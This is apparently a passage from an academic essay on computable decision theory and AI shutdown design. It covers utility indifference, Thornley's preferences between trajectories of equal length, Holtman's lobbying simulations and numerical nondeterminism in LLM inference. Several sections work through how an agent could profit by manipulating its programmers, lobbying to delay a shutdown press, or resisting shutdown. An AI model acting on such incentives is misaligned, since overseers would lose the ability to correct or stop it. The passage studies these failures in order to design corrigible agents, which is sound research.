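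The post's bets would also be hard to settle. A bookmaker that is a program can pay for "yes" when M halts, but it may never be able to confirm that "no" was right. It could pay for "no" in advance and reclaim the money if M halts. If the agent discounts by 1% a step and M halts at step k, "yes" is then worth 0.99^k and "no" is worth 1 − 0.99^k. "Yes" is the better answer only if M halts within 68 steps, which the agent can check by running M. But an agent that cares whether M ever halts, however late, still faces the post's problem.

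A commenter on the post points to Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, which requires only that ideal agents be limit-computable. Such an agent may change its answer, here from "no" to "yes" if M halts. Lopez-Wild adopts the intermediate standard described earlier, computability, for norms of both rational belief and choice.

### Coherence and resource arguments

*Coherence arguments* start from the fact that a trader can exploit some agents whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, by leading them round a circle of trades like the one described earlier. Their conclusion is that capable agents will act as expected utility maximisers. No program can do this exactly for all computable utilities, but a program can always choose an option within ε of the best and still be impossible to exploit in this way. Suppose it stores a fraction within ε/2 of each outcome's utility and uses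 only fractional probabilities. It can then compare the expected values of the stored fractions exactly, so it perfectly maximises a slightly different utility function and satisfies all the axioms. These expected values are within ε/2 of the original ones, so each choice is within ε of the best by the original utilities.

This works only if the agent rounds the utilities of outcomes. If it instead rounds the expected utilities of lotteries to the nearest 0.01, lotteries worth 0.506 and 0.504 round to 0.51 and 0.50, so it prefers the first. If each is mixed half and half with a lottery worth 0.500, the mixtures are worth 0.503 and 0.502. Both round to 0.50, so the agent has no preference between them, which violates independence. A trader might exploit this, but the agent loses at most 0.01 in expected utility with each mistake.

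Some coherence arguments also claim that agents with missing preferences will notice that traders can exploit them and will fill the gaps. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, replies that such agents can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational because it lets preferences depend on what has already happened. Thornley answers that designers only need to know that an agent can do it. Neither side relies on exact comparison.

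According to another familiar argument, most goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because doing so helps it achieve almost anything. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) accept in *Corrigibility* that "almost any utility function" gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and Thornley cites theorems by Turner and colleagues that support a similar conclusion. A simple calculation suggests that a tolerance changes little. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on lets the agent choose among three others, and each outcome's utility is a random number between 0 and 1. Staying on is best for 75% of such utility functions. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, staying on is better by more than ε for 74% of them, and shutdown is better by more than ε for 24%. The agent is free to do either for the remaining 2%, a share that rises to 19% with ε = 0.1.

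The gains can also be large. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Petrol cars earn it 2 each until people press a button to end petrol production, and electric cars always earn 1. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby to delay the press. Even with the weakest lobbying power that Holtman tried, the agent lobbies once and delays the press by a step. It loses one car, worth 2, but gains 10 in the next step, which is 9 after discounting. The agent could skip the lobbying only if its tolerance were at least 7, the value of three and a half petrol cars, and even then it might still lobby.

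### Utility indifference

Some safety designs require an AI to value two outcomes equally rather than prefer one. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The AI might respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considers making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

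Soares and colleagues study this idea in a three-step model. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's normal utility function applies. If they do, the agent receives a fixed payoff c for shutting down and less for anything else. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept some loss to prevent a press if c is too low, or to cause one if c is too high.

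For example, suppose the agent expects a normal utility of 10 and a 50% chance of a press. By manipulating its programmers it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, at a cost χ that it bears only if they don't press the button. Preventing a press is worthwhile when

0.9 · (10 − χ) + 0.1c > 0.5 · 10 + 0.5c,

that is, when c < 10 − 2.25χ. By a similar calculation, causing a press is worthwhile when c > 10 + 0.25χ. If χ is 0.1, any c between 9.775 and 10.025 removes both incentives. If χ is 0.001, c has to lie between 9.99775 and 10.00025. Soares and colleagues note the general pattern in a footnote: a value close to the exact balance may be enough if manipulation is expensive, but it must get closer as manipulation gets cheaper.

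In the model, c balances exactly when it equals the highest normal utility available. A program can compute this maximum to any accuracy, so a designer who knows a lower bound on the utility the agent loses by manipulating people can place c in the safe range. An exact tie would be needed only if manipulation lost the agent no utility, and even then an exactly indifferent agent might manipulate people.

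For more complicated shutdown goals, Soares and colleagues replace the fixed payoff with a balancing term. For each first action a, they add

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

to the agent's utility after a press. They prove that the agent will then accept no loss of normal utility, however small, to change the chance of a press. If a program computes f(a) slightly too high, by η, the value of each action rises by η times the chance of a press. The agent will then pay up to 0.4η to raise that chance from 50% to 90%. If f(a) is too low by η, it will pay as much to lower the chance from 50% to 10%. So the slightest error breaks the tie, but the resulting incentive is never larger than the error.

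In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbies for a later button press when electric cars earn 1.5 after the press, and for an earlier one when they earn 2.5. Of the seven values Holtman tried, only 2.0 gives the balance that stops the lobbying. Values very close to 2.0 should work too, because each lobbying action means one fewer car. Holtman then has the agent itself calculate the balance when people press the button, an idea credited to Armstrong.

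In another simulation, the balanced agent can press or disable the button itself. Doing either multiplies its car production in that step by some factor. At a factor of 0.99 the agent leaves the button alone, at 1.00 it is indifferent between the three options, and at 1.01 it always presses or disables the button. Holtman concludes that interfering with the button must reduce the agent's utility, and thinks designers can usually arrange this. For an agent with a tolerance, the loss must exceed ε. At a factor of 0.99 the loss is 0.2, a tenth of the value of a petrol car.

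Utility indifference has other faults that greater precision would not fix. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Soares and colleagues show that the agent would build a mechanical arm to press the button whenever the coin came up tails. It values every plan by what happens if the button stays unpressed, and with the arm in place, that happens only after heads. The agent therefore values the plan at 10 instead of 5. It also has no reason to make the machines it builds obey the button if doing so would lower its utility at all. Holtman proves that a revised design avoids this last fault in a large class of model worlds.

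### Missing preferences

Thornley thinks designers will rarely achieve exact indifference about shutdown, which he calls "a knife edge". If a short period of operation and a long one are exactly tied, any improvement to the long one gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (possible lives of the agent) of the same length. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and improving either one doesn't create a preference. This is a much stronger form of incomparability than the one in the small-improvement argument, where a large enough improvement may create a preference.

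Consider an agent that wants only paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it.

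Thornley derives this behaviour from a condition called *Neutrality*, which applies when one option is at least as good as another at every possible length and better at one or more. A program can confirm that the condition applies when the option is strictly better at every length, as in the table, but it generally cannot when the two options tie at some length.

Neutrality also doesn't settle whether to make a long-term investment, which is worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late. Thornley therefore extends it to a rule under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for the possible lengths of its life, ignoring their probabilities. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The rule still compares real numbers, so it needs a tolerance when two sums may be equal. But the sums don't depend on the probability of each length, so small errors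 in the utilities cannot make the agent value a longer life for its own sake. This is an advantage over utility indifference, where an error in the balancing term gives the agent a direct incentive to change the chance of shutdown.

Thornley's proposed training still includes an exact tie. Thornley would train the agent to be indifferent between two particular lotteries, to set how much a dollar in a short trajectory is worth relative to a dollar in a long one. If the agent ends up only nearly indifferent, this exchange rate will be slightly off, which affects how the agent invests but gives it no reason to resist shutdown.

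The proposal relies on the agent losing something by resisting shutdown. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. An agent with a tolerance might still resist when the loss is below ε, so ε has to be smaller than the smallest loss from any form of resistance that matters. Thornley also describes an agent that happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. This agent resists by accident and loses nothing by doing so, and Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down.

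### Machines with finite precision

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, so they can always tell whether two stored numbers are equal, but these numbers are usually approximations of the quantities that matter. For example, rounding errors in the first version of Holtman's simulator made a few simulated button presses happen one step late.

Language models show the effect on a large scale. At each step, the model scores every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Even under *greedy decoding*, where the computer always takes the token with the highest score, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

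Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

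Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the scores have to be. They ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, for 32,640 steps. The top token changed at 62 steps. At all of these, the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart, and about 4.4% of the steps with such a small gap changed. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. They also compared number formats on a single type of chip:

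| Format | Bits for the fractional part | Steps at which batching changed the top token |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 320 |

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found almost no variation in float32 across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size.

Changing the number format alters the text far more often than one might expect from these counts, because one changed token affects everything after it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared bfloat16 with float16 on the same hardware. Depending on the model and the task, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs. In one test of 100 mathematics problems, 59 outputs differed, and in 30 of those the two highest bfloat16 scores were exactly equal at the step examined. The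 computer compared the stored numbers correctly, but the model's scores might still differ if computed exactly.

Du and colleagues raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63% by recomputing the final scores in float32 whenever the top two were less than 0.001 apart. This added less than 4% to the running time. They also tried rounding close scores to multiples of 0.001 and breaking ties by a fixed order, but this did not help because the two formats' scores typically differed by about 0.026, far more than the rounding could remove.

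A near tie in score can still matter a great deal. One model solved 19 of 100 mathematics problems in only one of the two formats, even though its totals were almost the same, at 27 and 28. In a programming test, by contrast, the same model's programs passed or failed alike on 97.6% of problems, although only 26.2% of the outputs were identical. A token's score reflects the probability the model assigns to it, not the value of the whole answer that follows. The tolerance rule limits losses only in the quantity it compares, so a small loss of score does not guarantee a small loss of anything else.

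Engineers can make the outputs repeatable by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows its system by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. The computer then makes the same choice every time, but still bases it on approximations. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to widen the gap between their two highest scores. This removed 35% of the changes but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and the remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before.

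### Systems that are not explicit maximisers

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, and training need not produce one, so results about comparing utilities may have little bearing on such systems. A designer cannot add a balancing term to a utility function that does not exist or that nobody can read, which is a good reason to doubt that utility indifference could work on them. The lack of a readable utility function matters less for Thornley's proposal, which defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley and coauthors have trained simple agents to lack preferences in this sense, and report that the method worked well.

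The limits on choice apply to every program, however it works internally, so they also apply to trained systems. A description of a neural network as maximising computable utilities in every possible problem can at best be accurate to within some tolerance. Many systems built around a network also make explicit comparisons, for example when a program scores several candidate plans and carries out the highest-scoring one.

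Thornley's definition makes near ties and missing preferences look alike. An agent that follows the ramp rule has an ordinary utility function, but it chooses at random between options whose utilities differ by less than ε. A small improvement to one option may leave the choice random, which Thornley's definition counts as a gap in the agent's preferences. An observer can reveal a near tie by offering larger improvements, because the ramp agent's choice becomes predictable once the utilities differ by at least ε. If the choice stays random, ε may be larger than any improvement offered so far, so no finite series of offers can confirm that a preference is missing.
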